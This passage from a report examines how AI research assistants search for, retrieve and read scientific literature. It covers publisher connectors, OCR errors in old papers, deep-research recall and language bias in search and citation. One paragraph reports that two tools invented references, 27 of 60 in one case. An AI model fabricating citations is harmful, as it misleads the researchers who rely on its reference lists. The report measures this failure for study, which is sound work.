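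Wiley launched its connector in October 2025, according to UKSG's *Wiley launches interoperable platform to power scientific discovery* (2025). It works with Claude, Perplexity and Mistral's Le Chat, among others. The documentation for *Wiley AI Gateway* listed over 3 million articles in November 2025, and Obot's *Scholar Gateway*, an entry in a software directory, now lists more than 8 million. A normal library subscription doesn't cover the connector. Existing Wiley subscribers will have to upgrade after a trial period, according to Anthropic's *Using the Scholar Gateway Connector in Claude*.

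Wiley's platform holds most of the Spanish plume articles, but the connector was designed for a different kind of search. The version Tay tested matched passages to a question by meaning and returned 20 results at a time. It couldn't search for exact words, so an article on flooding that mentions the Spanish plume once could easily rank too low to appear. Wiley's own evaluation implied that when a paper was searched for by its DOI, it was missing from the top ten results about 15% of the time. Wiley told Tay that it planned to improve the search, perhaps by adding keywords. The documentation also says that the connector handles only text, so it would probably miss an old article that Wiley holds only as page images.

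Other licensed collections have explicit age limits. Elsevier's research assistant, LeapSpace, draws on more than 23 million full-text articles and books, including 42% of all research articles published since 2021, according to *Elsevier LeapSpace Sets a New Standard for Research-Grade AI* (2026). Other publishers can add their journals, as AIP Publishing (2026) agreed to do in November, but Elsevier's page for prospective partners, *Inquire about LeapSpace today, the research-grade AI workspace*, offers to index only up to the past 25 years of their content. Valyu, which sells data to AI developers, offers start-ups the full text of more than a million of Wiley's health and life-science articles at $12 per 1,000 results, but only from 2019 onwards.

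A 25-year limit would exclude all 18 of the Spanish plume articles from before 2000, and a collection that started in 2019 would exclude most of the 102. Services like these could fill much of the missing middle, but even older work could be overlooked more often, because an assistant with millions of recent full texts has less need to search elsewhere.

Several more arrangements date from the autumn of 2026. IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, is licensing its books and journals for use in AI answers but not for training (Holst, 2026, *Cashmere and IOP Publishing to expand access to trusted physical sciences research*). Six publishers, including Sage and the BMJ group, agreed to let the Swedish start-up Redpine use more than 20 million papers for a fee per use, according to Times Higher Education's *Publishers to share 20 million research papers with AI start-up* (2026). That deal also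 includes Wanfang Data, a large collection of Chinese research.

Oxford University Press is testing an arrangement closer to the Manchester login. *New pilot launched to connect trusted scholarship with AI-powered research* (Clough, 2026) describes a trial running from October to December with selected students and researchers at Harvard, Oxford and the Wharton School. They can use ChatGPT to query the press's publications that their institution already pays for, and the press will study whether this access improves the answers.

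A connector to one publisher searches only what that publisher provides, but the Spanish plume articles were spread over seven publisher groups. *Silverchair launches multi-publisher MCP pilot, expanding access to research from independent publishers* (Hansen, 2026) announced a service that brings several smaller publishers together. Tay points out that libraries tried something similar in the 2000s, with software that sent one query to many databases at once. It was slow, its connections often broke, and it could not rank results from different sources properly, so libraries replaced it with central indexes. Language models may be better at combining the results, but a user would still need a connection to every relevant publisher.

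The articles a login can open also depend on the university. The University of Delaware ended its subscription to Wiley's journal package in January 2026, but its readers keep access to Wiley articles published through the end of 2025, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Wiley Journal Access*. The latest Spanish plume article is from 2023, so an agent with a Delaware login could still open the ones from Wiley. If a topic's important papers came out this year, the same agent could miss them.

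## Calcium-binding measurements from the 1980s: finding and reading old papers

An assistant that finds and opens an old paper can still misread it. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested finding and reading separately, using the same set of old papers for both. The papers report how strongly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps switch on contraction in heart muscle.

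The answer key was a table that Niederer had helped compile twenty years earlier. *A quantitative analysis of cardiac myocyte relaxation*, by Niederer, Hunter and Smith, collected 40 measurements from 19 papers, many of them from the 1980s, for a 2006 computer model of the heartbeat.

### Reading the papers

Romanov and colleagues could get only 18 of the 19 papers themselves. They gave these one at a time to seven models, with a detailed prompt written by an expert. For each measurement, a model had to report the binding strength in two forms, as well as five facts about the experiment: the species, the temperature, the form of the protein, the measuring method and the magnesium concentration. Each model read each paper five times.

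GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of these items right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 90.6%, an average of 92.6%. The other four models averaged 86.4%. Models did better on the binding strengths, where the top three averaged 97.1%, than on the experimental details. They identified the form of the protein correctly in only 80.7% of cases. A binding strength means little without such details. For example, troponin C has two kinds of calcium site, and magnesium competes with calcium for one of them.

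Models scored lowest on Hofmann and Fuchs (1987, 62.4% on average), Pan and Solaro (1987, 66.1%), and Parsons and colleagues (1997, 75.5%). The experimenters used muscle fibres or filaments, so a model had to work out from the methods section how they had made each measurement, and sometimes had to calculate the binding strength. In the hardest papers, the value in Niederer's table came from the text, while the papers' own tables listed other constants, some of which contradicted that value.

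Other problems had more to do with the papers' age. Many of the older papers have short or incomplete methods sections. Papers from the 1980s also use different terms, and models that follow instructions very literally, such as Opus 4.7, had trouble when the prompt didn't allow for the old vocabulary. Two papers were available only as page images, and OCR had corrupted their exponents.

Scores on the two 1987 papers varied widely between models. Opus 4.7 scored 0% on Hofmann and Fuchs, while Kimi K2.6 scored 94.3%. Gemini scored 17.1% on Pan and Solaro, while GPT-5.5 scored 100%. The marking made the low scores look worse, because a model that missed a binding constant lost all seven items for that measurement. Romanov and colleagues don't compare accuracy by year of publication, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the papers' age and how much from their subject.

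Most users also don't have an expert's prompt. When the models wrote their own prompts and used them on eight of the papers, GPT-5.5's score fell from 95.6% to 90.3%. Opus 4.8 scored 85.5%, and the other five scored between 57.8% and 74.5%. Even with the expert's prompt, GPT-5.5 returned 2.7 unwanted entries for each measurement in the answer key. The 18 papers contain 39 measurements, so someone would have to check about 105 extra entries.

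### What one wrong exponent does

Papers give binding strength as an association constant *K*, or as a dissociation constant *K*d, which is 1/*K*. *K*d is the calcium concentration at which half of the sites are full. At a calcium concentration *c*, the share of sites that are full is

*c* / (*c* + *K*d)

According to *Physiology of intracellular calcium buffering*, one kind of site on troponin C has a *K*d of about 100 nanomolar (nM), so its association constant *K* is about 10⁷ per molar. The calcium concentration in the cell between heartbeats is also about 100 nM, so about half of these sites are full. Misreading the exponent in *K* would greatly change that fraction.

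| *K* as read (per molar) | *K*d | Sites full at 100 nM calcium |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ (correct) | 100 nM | 50% |
| 10⁶ | 1,000 nM | 9% |
| 10⁸ | 10 nM | 91% |
| 107 (superscript lost) | about 9,300,000 nM | 0.001% |

The last error is so large that a physiologist would notice it, and a model might detect it too. The tenfold errors are more dangerous because they look reasonable. *Fluorescent Protein-Based Ca2+ Sensor Reveals Global, Divalent Cation-Dependent Conformational Changes* reports constants of 3 × 10⁵ and 1.5 × 10⁷ per molar for different sites on one modified troponin C, so a value of 10⁶ per molar would not stand out.

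Such errors are common in scanned text. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) found that software often misread, replaced or dropped raised footnote numbers, and sometimes turned commas into dots. In *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), GPT-4o had trouble with minus signs on low-resolution pages of mathematics. Losing the minus sign from a *K*d of 10⁻⁷ molar would make the value fourteen orders of magnitude too large.

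Simple checks can catch some of these mistakes. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to build a database of the optical properties of crystals from published papers. They audited 112 values that their software had accepted from three papers and found 30 defective. Checks that needed no outside data, mainly rules about crystal symmetry, caught 21 of the 30.

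For calcium binding, *K* times *K*d must equal 1. If a paper prints both constants, checking their product exposes a corrupted exponent in either one. The check doesn't help if the paper prints only one and the model calculates the other, because an error in the first carries over to the second and the product is still 1.

### How accurately software reads old pages

Several developers test their OCR systems on olmOCR-bench, a set of 7,010 pass-or-fail checks on 1,403 pages. A formula check, for example, tests whether the software's version would look the same as the original when displayed (*olmOCR 2*, 2025). *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) compares nine systems, including olmOCR 2 from October 2025.

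| Type of page | olmOCR 2 | Lowest of nine | Highest of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scans with mathematics | 82.1% | 72.3% | 91.3% |
| Other old scans | 48.3% | 41.8% | 58.2% |
| Tables | 84.3% | 84.3% | 92.9% |
| Mathematics from arXiv | 82.9% | 82.6% | 91.1% |

The best score for formulas is about the same on old scans as on arXiv papers, so age alone no longer seems to make printed mathematics much harder to read. Scores on the other old scans are far lower. According to *Falcon Perception* (2026), the benchmark's old scans include pages with degraded ink and print showing through from the other side. A cleanly printed journal article from 1987 is probably more like the mathematics scans.

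General-purpose models do about as well as many of the specialized systems. In *Falcon Perception*'s comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 84.9% on old mathematics, 47.5% on other old scans and 84.9% on tables.

Most of the figures in the table come from the systems' developers. When Rangapur and colleagues ran six of the systems, overall scores were 1.8 to 5.7 points lower than the developers' figures. Rangapur and colleagues work for a company that makes OCR software, but they report that old scans are their system's weakest category, at 48.9%.

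OCRia-1 failed 440 checks on arXiv formulas, but in 143 of them its formula was correct and only the notation differed. A constant in the middle of a sentence is also easier to read than most formulas, so the error rate for binding constants may be lower than in the table.

Another disadvantage of scans without a text layer is that software can give a model only the page image. *olmOCR* reports that models given only the image tended to complete unfinished sentences and to invent text where the image was unclear.

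### Mistakes in the human table

Romanov and colleagues also found several mistakes in Niederer's table, because almost all the models disagreed with it in the same places. The table used the wrong factor to convert between *K*d and *K*, listed a temperature as 25°C instead of "room temperature", and paired some magnesium concentrations with the wrong measurements. They corrected the table and scored the models against the new version. This method would not reveal a mistake that the models and the table shared.

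Disagreement between runs can also show which answers to check. Across all seven models, 76.4% of the items were right in all five runs, 4.4% were wrong in all five and 19.2% varied. In a separate test, models judged whether papers on brain organoids (small lab-grown models of brain tissue) followed reporting guidelines. A model's answer matched the human reviewers' agreed answer in 93.2% of cases when all five runs gave the same answer, but the majority answer matched in only 55.2% when the runs split three to two.

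Using different models helped more than running one model repeatedly. A majority vote of five models agreed with the reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for five runs of the same model.

### Finding the papers

For the search test, Romanov and colleagues asked seven deep-research tools for up to 20 primary research papers from before 2005 and the measurements in them. They ran each tool five times and counted how many of the 19 papers behind Niederer's table it found.

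Opus 4.8 did best, with an average recall of 53.7%, or about ten papers. Its runs found between 37% and 74% of the papers. GPT-5.5 averaged 38.9%, and Edison, a tool built for searching scientific literature, averaged 29.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro found between 5% and 37%. Mistral 3.5 listed an average of 4.4 papers per run, so its average recall could not have exceeded about 23%.

Two of the seven tools invented references. Qwen3.7-Plus cited 60 different papers over its five runs, of which 27 did not exist and only two of the other 33 had fully correct details. GLM-5.2 invented 20 of its 69.

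The 20-paper limit makes the recall figures look worse. A tool that listed all 19 papers in Niederer's table would have room for only one other. If it listed eight other relevant papers, it could include at most 12 of the 19, a recall of 63%. Some of the 19 may therefore have been left out to make room for papers that were just as useful.

Paywalls don't fully explain the low recall either. Of the real papers the tools cited, 37% were closed or paywalled, so the tools were not limited to free papers. But this figure doesn't cover the papers they missed, and a tool can cite a closed paper after seeing only its abstract. Romanov and colleagues think access may have contributed. It could have mattered most for Edison, since 91% of the papers it cited were free.

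The test found low recall for old work, but it had no comparison group of recent papers, so it can't show whether recall was lower than for new work. In Zhang and colleagues' test, deep-research tools also missed most of the papers, which were mainly recent, but the tasks were too different to compare directly.

The tools also reported few of the measurements correctly. Opus 4.8 got 39.9% of the items right and GPT-5.5 got 37.1%, whereas the top three models had scored over 90% when given the papers and an expert's prompt. Much of the difference must come from papers that the tools never found. When a tool identified a measurement and gave a binding constant, the number was usually close, with 89% of the *K* values and 84% of the *K*d values within a factor of two.

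### Different papers on each run

The large differences between Opus 4.8's runs are not unusual. For *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled*, Romanov and Niederer (2025) gave three deep-research tools the same prompt three times each, asking for papers on a technique for splitting a problem into smaller ones. They measured the overlap between two reference lists by dividing the number of shared references by the number of distinct references in the two lists combined.

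If two lists are the same length and their overlap is *J*, the share of one list that also appears in the other is 2*J*/(1 + *J*). The table includes this estimate.

| Tool | References per run | Average overlap | Share reappearing (estimate) | Different papers in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15–25 | 31% | 47% | 40 |
| Claude | 33–44 | 23% | 37% | 81 |
| Gemini | 23–44 | 9% | 17% | 66 |

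Romanov and Niederer interpret ChatGPT's 31% as meaning that roughly 70% of its references changed between runs, but the real figure is closer to half. This is still a lot for anyone who runs a search once and assumes the results cover the literature.

Other tests found both more and less variation. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) asked Asta, the Allen Institute's research assistant, the same questions twice. For one question, 21 of the first run's 22 references reappeared, but only 13 of 38 did for another. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's tool one cybersecurity question ten times, and the median overlap between its lists of sources was just over 1%.

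Pykälä and Kaski matched sources by web address, so the same article at two addresses counted as two sources. Their question was also very open-ended, and many different web pages could have supported the same point. A narrow question with a few dozen relevant papers should give more consistent results.

Combining runs is an easy way to find more papers. In Romanov and Niederer's test, three runs found about twice as many papers as one. Using several tools also helped, since 136 of the 157 papers came from only one of the three tools. Only three papers appeared in all nine runs. The test had no answer key, so it's unclear how many of the extra papers were useful.

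The calcium study has an answer key, and its results suggest that combining runs would help with old papers. Opus 4.8's best run found 14 of the 19 papers, so its five runs together found at least 74%. If every paper had the same 53.7% chance of being found in each run, and the runs were independent, five runs would find 1 − 0.463⁵, or about 98%. The true figure is probably lower, because a paper that is hard to find in one run is usually hard to find in the next.

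## Searching in English for studies written in other languages

Repeating a search doesn't help if a study uses different terms from the query, and translating the query doesn't always solve this. For example, researchers writing in English use "remediation" for the way a new medium, such as the e-book, borrows and reworks the conventions of an older one. Researchers writing in Spanish study the same process in the history of the book, but don't use *remediación* or cite the English studies that introduced the term. Searching in English, searching with a literal translation and checking the English papers' reference lists could therefore all miss the Spanish work.

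Moulaison-Sandy, Castaño-Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *AI literature review systems*, chose e-reading as a test topic because its Spanish and English literatures differ in this way. They used the paid versions of Jenni.ai, Scite, OpenRead and Wisio, four tools that write literature reviews. They asked each for a one-page review of e-reading in Spanish and English, then adjusted the request to suit the tool. Scite and Wisio gave ten references each, and Jenni.ai and OpenRead gave three. None of the references were invented.

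Getting Spanish sources was harder. Jenni.ai and Wisio didn't supply enough references even in English, and requests for Spanish ones failed. Wisio seemed to take its references only from PubMed and Crossref, a registry of DOIs. OpenRead was the only tool that let the team specify the source language, but the references it listed didn't match the citations in its text. Scite wrote the best review and could write it in Spanish, but had no setting for source language. A review in Spanish can be based entirely on English papers, so a user who changes the output language may wrongly assume that the search has changed too.

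Moulaison-Sandy and colleagues didn't count the cited works by language or list the papers that a good review should include, so there is no recall figure for either literature. To see where Spanish or Chinese studies might be missed, we have to look at each step separately.

### How much of an index is in English

OpenAlex labels 75% of its articles from 2000 to 2020 as English, compared with 96% in Web of Science. For *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024), Céspedes, Kozlowski and colleagues checked a sample of 6,836 articles by hand and found that about 15% had the wrong language label. They estimated that 68% of the articles in OpenAlex are in English. Around 5.5 million Chinese articles and 4 million Russian ones were labeled as English.

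OpenAlex made these mistakes because it assigned each article's language based on the abstract, or the title if there was no abstract, and many journals print English versions of both. This mostly helps people searching in English, because an English abstract lets an English query match a Chinese paper. The wrong labels cause problems when a user filters by language. Céspedes and colleagues estimate that OpenAlex has 2.86 times as many Russian articles as it labels Russian, and 95.5% of its Russian labels are correct. A filter for Russian would therefore have found about a third (0.955/2.86) of the Russian articles. The same calculation gives about a third for Chinese.

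The language labels have since improved. *Sorting the Babble in Babel* (Holmberg Sainte-Marie, Kozlowski and colleagues, 2025) compared several language detectors on OpenAlex records, and OpenAlex adopted one of the paper's recommended methods when it rebuilt its system in late 2025. OpenAlex staff then reviewed a sample of works whose label had changed and reported that the new label was correct in the vast majority of cases.

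A better label doesn't add any text to a record, though. Holmberg Sainte-Marie and colleagues found that, among the eleven most common languages, only English, Chinese and Indonesian had both an abstract and a journal name in most records. Most Italian records have only a title. A recent Italian paper can therefore be as hard to search for as the 1959 hexamethonium article, and its title may not even be in English.

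Semantic Scholar appears to have a smaller share of non-English work than OpenAlex. *Since the Scientific Literature Is Multilingual, Our Models Should Be Too* (Ebrahimi and Church, 2024) found that 85% of abstracts in Semantic Scholar's June 2023 data were in English, based on three samples of about 29 million abstracts each. French, Spanish, Chinese, Portuguese and Indonesian made up another 10%. The 85% isn't directly comparable with the 68% for OpenAlex, because it leaves out records without abstracts and counts a Chinese paper with an English abstract as English.

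Developers can also decide not to work on other languages. Elicit describes its assistant on a help page as "optimized and intended for English-language searches and results". Users can try queries in other languages, but the company warns that quality will vary widely and that it isn't currently working on support for them. The page dates from when Semantic Scholar was Elicit's main source.

### Regional databases

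For most languages, these indexes depend on databases that universities and governments run for their own region. Two of the best, SciELO and Redalyc, host free journals from across Latin America, and their records are good enough that OpenAlex can collect them even for small journals. Céspedes and colleagues credit such databases for OpenAlex's performance in Spanish and Portuguese, where more than 90% of its language labels were correct.

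China's largest database, CNKI, is much harder to reach from outside. In *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025) investigated why the number of papers from China in OpenAlex rose steeply until 2011 and then collapsed, while Web of Science and Scopus showed steady growth. Among the papers from China that OpenAlex had labelled as English, 60–70% came from CNKI between 2003 and 2011, but almost none did by 2016. The team opened 100 of these CNKI papers from each of seven years and found that 99% were in Chinese.

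For the 50 journals with the steepest falls, OpenAlex had 55,536 papers from 2011 but only 114 from 2016. It had collected the articles of 49 of these journals from CNKI. Zheng and colleagues suspect that CNKI blocked automated collection when it tightened its restrictions on overseas users. Even before the fall, OpenAlex had only a small and erratic share of the CNKI papers from Tsinghua and Peking universities.

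An assistant that relies on OpenAlex could therefore find a Chinese paper from 2010 but miss its 2018 sequel in the same journal, even though older papers are usually harder to find. The team used a copy of OpenAlex from June 2024, and the index has grown a lot since then. OpenAlex says its rebuilt system added 190 million works, including datasets and software, from thousands of repositories and other sources, but it doesn't say whether any came from CNKI. Tools can also pay for access to Chinese research through Redpine, which has a deal with Wanfang Data.

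### Why an English query can favour a weaker English paper

Even if the index includes a Spanish study, the search has to rank it high enough for the model to read. Keyword search struggles here because it can only return documents that contain the query's words. *Language Bias in Information Retrieval* (2025) confirmed that a standard keyword method mostly returned documents in the language of the query, while a search by meaning returned documents in other languages much more often.

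In a search by meaning, the software ranks documents by how closely their vectors, the lists of numbers that an encoder produces, point in the same direction as the query's. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of the query vector *q* and the document vector *d*:

cos(*q*, *d*) = (*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + …) / (|*q*| × |*d*|)

Here |*q*| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction.

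An encoder's vectors reflect a text's language as well as its content, so a paper and its Spanish translation, which ideally would have the same vector, get different ones. In this invented example, each vector has three numbers: how much the text is about e-reading, how much it is about something else, and its language, with English positive and Spanish negative.

| Text | E-reading | Other subjects | Language | Similarity to query |
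|---|---|---|---|---|
| English query | 3 | 0 | 1 | |
| Spanish study, entirely about e-reading | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.80 |
| English study, partly about e-reading | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

The Spanish study's similarity is (9 + 0 − 1)/(√10 × √10), or 0.80. The English study's is (6 + 0 + 1)/(√10 × √6), or 0.90. The English study ranks higher although the Spanish one fits the subject better. One such mistake does little harm if the assistant reads the first 500 results, but a thousand partly relevant English papers with the same advantage can push the Spanish study out of those 500.

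Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, measured this effect and tried to remove it. They took about 533,000 English passages with translations and, for each language, averaged the difference between the translation's vector and the original's. They then subtracted this average from the vector of every document in that language. In the example, the average difference would be (0, 0, −2). Subtracting it changes the Spanish study's vector to (3, 0, 1), the same as the query's, and raises their similarity to 1.

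One of their tests used a collection with every passage in 14 languages, so each question had 14 correct results. For one English question, 10 of the top 14 results from an encoder called multilingual-e5-large were irrelevant English passages. In another test, on speeches from the European Parliament, the encoder's first 20 results included on average 30% of all relevant speeches, but only 9.5% of those in languages other than English. The results must have included more than 30% of the relevant English speeches, so the recall ratio for the other languages was below about 0.31.

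The correction raised this encoder's average ranking score from 0.633 to 0.737, on a scale where 1 means that the search put the most relevant documents at the top. Another encoder, bge-m3, improved only from 0.715 to 0.717, presumably because it had much less of this bias to remove. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (2025) also found big differences between encoders. Multilingual-E5 favoured the query's language almost as strongly as keyword search did, whereas the encoder Nomic retrieved documents in different languages much more evenly. The size of the problem in an assistant therefore depends on its encoder.

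Some older encoders can't process other scripts. SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers that underlies encoders such as Specter, has an English vocabulary. Ebrahimi and Church found that it replaced about 93% of the pieces of a typical Chinese abstract with a marker meaning "unknown", compared with 0.06% for a multilingual model. The vector then depends on what is left, often numbers and a few names. English-only models that summarize papers can fail in a similar way. One used on Semantic Scholar's website summarized a Japanese paper about ants and aphids in a citrus orchard as a case report on a five-year-old boy with encephalitis.

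### When every document is in Chinese

There is also good evidence that English queries can find Chinese research. In *NeuCLIRTech*, Lawrie, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) built a test from 396,209 abstracts in 1,980 Chinese academic journals. They hired 22 graduate students and a postdoc who knew Chinese and had research training in the relevant fields. These annotators wrote research topics and judged whether abstracts found by various systems would be worth reading for a paper on the topic. The final test has 110 topics, each in English and Chinese.

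The best encoder, Qwen3-8B, had a ranking score of 0.472 with the English queries and 0.480 with the Chinese ones. When extra software re-sorted the first results, the best scores were 0.533 and 0.542. In both cases, the English score was less than 2% lower, even though chemistry and engineering abstracts are full of specialist vocabulary.

This is compatible with the bias that Jang and colleagues found, because every document in the collection was in Chinese. If an encoder lowers the score of every Chinese document by roughly the same amount, their order doesn't change. The penalty matters when they are ranked together with English documents, as in Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex. An assistant could reduce its effect by searching the documents in each language separately, although unreliable language labels would put many of them in the wrong group.

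Software that re-sorts search results can also bring the bias back. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that such software favoured documents in English and in the language of the query. With one popular model, documents in those languages made up around 60% of those selected. English documents may have been the best available for some questions, so that percentage alone doesn't measure bias.

### Which documents models cite

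Once the assistant has retrieved a foreign study, the model still has to use it. In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a document's language affects this by changing only the language. They took 270 everyday questions from a Reddit forum and English web documents that people had collected to answer them, then machine-translated the documents into eight languages. OpenAI's o3 wrote answers with citations, and the team kept 792 statements after checking that the cited document supported each one.

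They then gave other models the question, the documents and one of these statements, and checked whether each model's most likely next token was the number of the correct document. They repeated this with the correct document in each language in turn and the other documents in English. They needed the models' internal probabilities, so they tested six models that anyone can download. The table shows the results for the two largest and the average drop for all six.

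| Language of the correct document | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B | Average drop from English, six models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 86.2% | 85.9% | |
| Spanish | 80.2% | 76.0% | 8.1 |
| French | 79.0% | 77.4% | 8.8 |
| Russian | 77.1% | 74.5% | 9.7 |
| Chinese | 75.4% | 74.1% | 11.1 |
| Korean | 77.5% | 69.2% | 12.4 |
| Arabic | 78.4% | 67.3% | 12.8 |
| Bengali | 77.9% | 68.8% | 18.0 |
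| Swahili | 74.0% | 67.3% | 23.9 |

All six models cited English documents most accurately. Larger models were more accurate with English documents than smaller ones, but the gap between English and other languages didn't reliably shrink with size. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell by 18.6 points when the document was in Arabic, while a much smaller Llama model's fell by 7.9 points from a lower starting point. The drop was also larger when the document was in the middle of the list.

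Ki and colleagues checked whether poor translations caused some of the drop. They found no meaningful link between translation quality and the size of the drop, and a different translation system gave consistent results. It is harder to say whether the models preferred English or understood it better, because either or both would lower the score.

In another experiment, the team used 231 questions, each with one relevant document and one irrelevant document on a similar topic. Accuracy fell when only the irrelevant document was in English and rose when only the relevant one was. The models sometimes cited an irrelevant English document instead of a relevant one in another language.

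These tests used web pages and encyclopedia articles, not scientific studies, and each model only had to give the source of a finished statement. In a real review, the model also writes the statements and could leave out a foreign study's findings, so the true effect might be larger than the table shows. It might also be smaller in today's leading models, which are much stronger than these six.

For Spanish, Llama 3.3's accuracy was 0.88 times its accuracy for English, while multilingual-e5-large had a recall ratio below 0.31 in the parliamentary test. The two experiments are too different to compare exactly, but they suggest that an assistant with a biased encoder loses many more foreign-language studies in ranking than when the model chooses what to cite.

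### Compared with people

In the same table, Gemma identified the right document 74% of the time when it was in Swahili. A review team with no Swahili speaker could not do that without a translation, and many teams don't try. Golder's vaping review, for example, did not accept the three non-English reviews that Elicit found.

Human researchers overwhelmingly cite works in English. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, examined 1.48 billion references in papers from 1990 to 2023 and found that 98.9% were to works in English. The true share is somewhat lower, because the OpenAlex database labels many non-English papers as English and has fewer citation links for them. In the Dimensions database, English accounted for 85.5% of publications in 2023, down from 93.9% in 1990. Publications in Indonesian, Portuguese and Spanish grew faster than those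 in English over the period.

If 5% of an assistant's references were to works in languages other than English, that would be more than four times the share in human reference lists, but less than a sixth of the 32% of OpenAlex articles that Céspedes and colleagues estimate are not in English. As with old papers, how well the assistant does depends on the standard used. Neither standard is the share of *relevant* studies in other languages, which depends on the research question. A review of rice farming in Indonesia will need far more papers in Indonesian than a review of particle physics will.

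People also favour the language they write in. Indonesian made up only 2.7% of publications in 2023, but more than a quarter of the references in Indonesian papers are to other Indonesian papers, partly because these papers often study local subjects. Ki and colleagues saw a similar tendency in models when they translated the questions and answers into the eight other languages. In 28 of 48 combinations of model and language, the model cited most accurately when the correct document was in the language of the question and the other documents were in English.

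### Asking in more than one language

If models and encoders favour the language of the query, asking the same question in several languages should find more studies. Jang and colleagues describe earlier systems that translate a query into many languages, search with each version and merge the results. They consider this effective, though it makes the system slower and more complex. An assistant that already runs dozens of searches for one report could probably handle a few more in Spanish or Chinese.

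Putting several languages into one query is riskier than searching in each language separately, because the mix can make the results worse. *When Does Mixing Help?* (2026) tested blending the vectors of the same query in two languages. Adding some English to a Chinese query improved the search even when all the documents were in Chinese, but adding Chinese to an English query consistently made it worse at finding English documents.

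A literal translation would still miss the Spanish research on remediation. The model would have to search for the term that Spanish-speaking researchers use, either from the start or after finding it in a Spanish paper that an earlier search turned up. Users can ask the assistant to list the terms that researchers use in each language before it starts searching. They can also ask it to check national databases as well as OpenAlex, as Zheng and colleagues advise for anyone looking for work in other languages. A coding agent with a library login might be able to search CNKI in the user's browser.

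Repositories could make some of this unnecessary by offering search by meaning across languages, which COAR, an international association of repositories, proposed in November 2025. COAR's *Multilingual and Non-English Content* page presents the proposal as an invitation to discuss how such a search could develop, without a fixed technical design. But this search would still cover only the papers in the repositories' records. Even a perfect Chinese query to the 2024 copy of OpenAlex would have missed nearly everything that those 50 Chinese journals published in 2016.

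## Whether leaving out non-English studies changes the conclusion

An assistant that misses every Chinese study on a question can still give the right answer if the English studies show the same thing. Researchers have tested how often this happens by removing the non-English studies from finished reviews and recalculating the results. In medicine, the conclusions nearly always stayed the same. Ecologists have run fewer tests, but in one of them the result changed direction.

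### Conservation studies in 16 languages

Amano, Berdejo-Espinola and colleagues (2021), in *Tapping into non-English-language science for the conservation of global biodiversity*, screened 419,679 papers from 326 journals in 16 languages for studies that tested whether a conservation measure works. They found 1,234, about one in every 340. The Conservation Evidence database, which uses the same criteria, had 4,412 studies in English, so the non-English studies made up 22% of the combined total.

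The team divided the world map into cells two degrees on a side, about 220 km across at the equator. The English studies covered 952 cells, and the non-English studies added 238, an increase of 25%. Many of the non-English studies came from parts of Asia, Russia, northern Africa and Latin America with few English ones. The gains were smaller for most individual animal groups.

| Group | Increase in map cells covered | Species added |
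|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 12% | 9 (5%) |
| Birds | 16% | 217 (32%) |
| Mammals | 12% | 64 (9%) |

In 10 of the 16 languages, the studies tended to have weaker designs than English ones, such as comparing a site before and after a measure without also tracking an untreated site. A strict reviewer might therefore exclude many of the 1,234 non-English studies or give them little weight. Spanish and Portuguese studies were about as strong as English ones.

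These figures measure coverage. They don't show whether any average result would change, because the team didn't pool the results. But someone trying to protect one of the 217 extra bird species would find no evidence about it in the English part of the database.

### When English and Japanese studies disagree

*Ignoring non‐English‐language studies may bias ecological meta‐analyses* (Konno, Akasaka and colleagues, 2020) compared the results of English-language and Japanese-language studies in meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies into an average. The team found 40 articles that contained ecological meta-analyses and had at least one author at a Japanese institution. Of these, 36 had used only studies in English. Only three articles had enough results in both languages to compare, and they contained four suitable meta-analyses.

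| Subject | Results from Japanese-language studies | Average effect in English studies, compared with Japanese ones |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned rice fields and biodiversity | 47 of 58 (81%) | Opposite direction |
| Light and the lifespan of leaves | 34 of 134 (25%) | 23% stronger |
| Forest thinning and ground plants | 24 of 65 (37%) | No significant difference |
| Forest thinning and young trees | 15 of 41 (37%) | 52% smaller, but not clearly significant |

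Abandoning rice fields was good for biodiversity on average in the studies published in English, but bad in those published in Japanese and in all the studies combined. Every study took place in Japan, so the country can't explain the difference, but the mix of species can. All 13 results for amphibians and fish, and 90% of those for plants, came from papers in Japanese, and abandonment harms these groups most. The difference between the languages disappeared when Konno and colleagues allowed for species group and type of landscape, so the average from the English papers could be misleading even if every paper was accurate.

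The leaf studies still differed after similar adjustments. Konno and colleagues suggest that researchers with weaker results may publish in Japanese because they don't expect an international journal to accept their work. Leaving out the Japanese-language studies made the overall effect look 7% stronger.

The pattern was reversed for forest thinning, where the Japanese studies found a much larger effect on ground plants than the English ones did. This comparison includes only results reported with a measure of their variation, which a meta-analysis needs to weight them by precision. The difference may be because some of the Japanese studies treated repeated measurements from one place as independent.

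Four meta-analyses are too few to show how common such differences are. The significance tests also treated all results as independent, although as many as 36 could come from the same study. Chance could therefore explain more of the differences than the tests suggest. In the rice-field case, the average for English-language studies came from 11 results in six studies.

### Why most medical conclusions held

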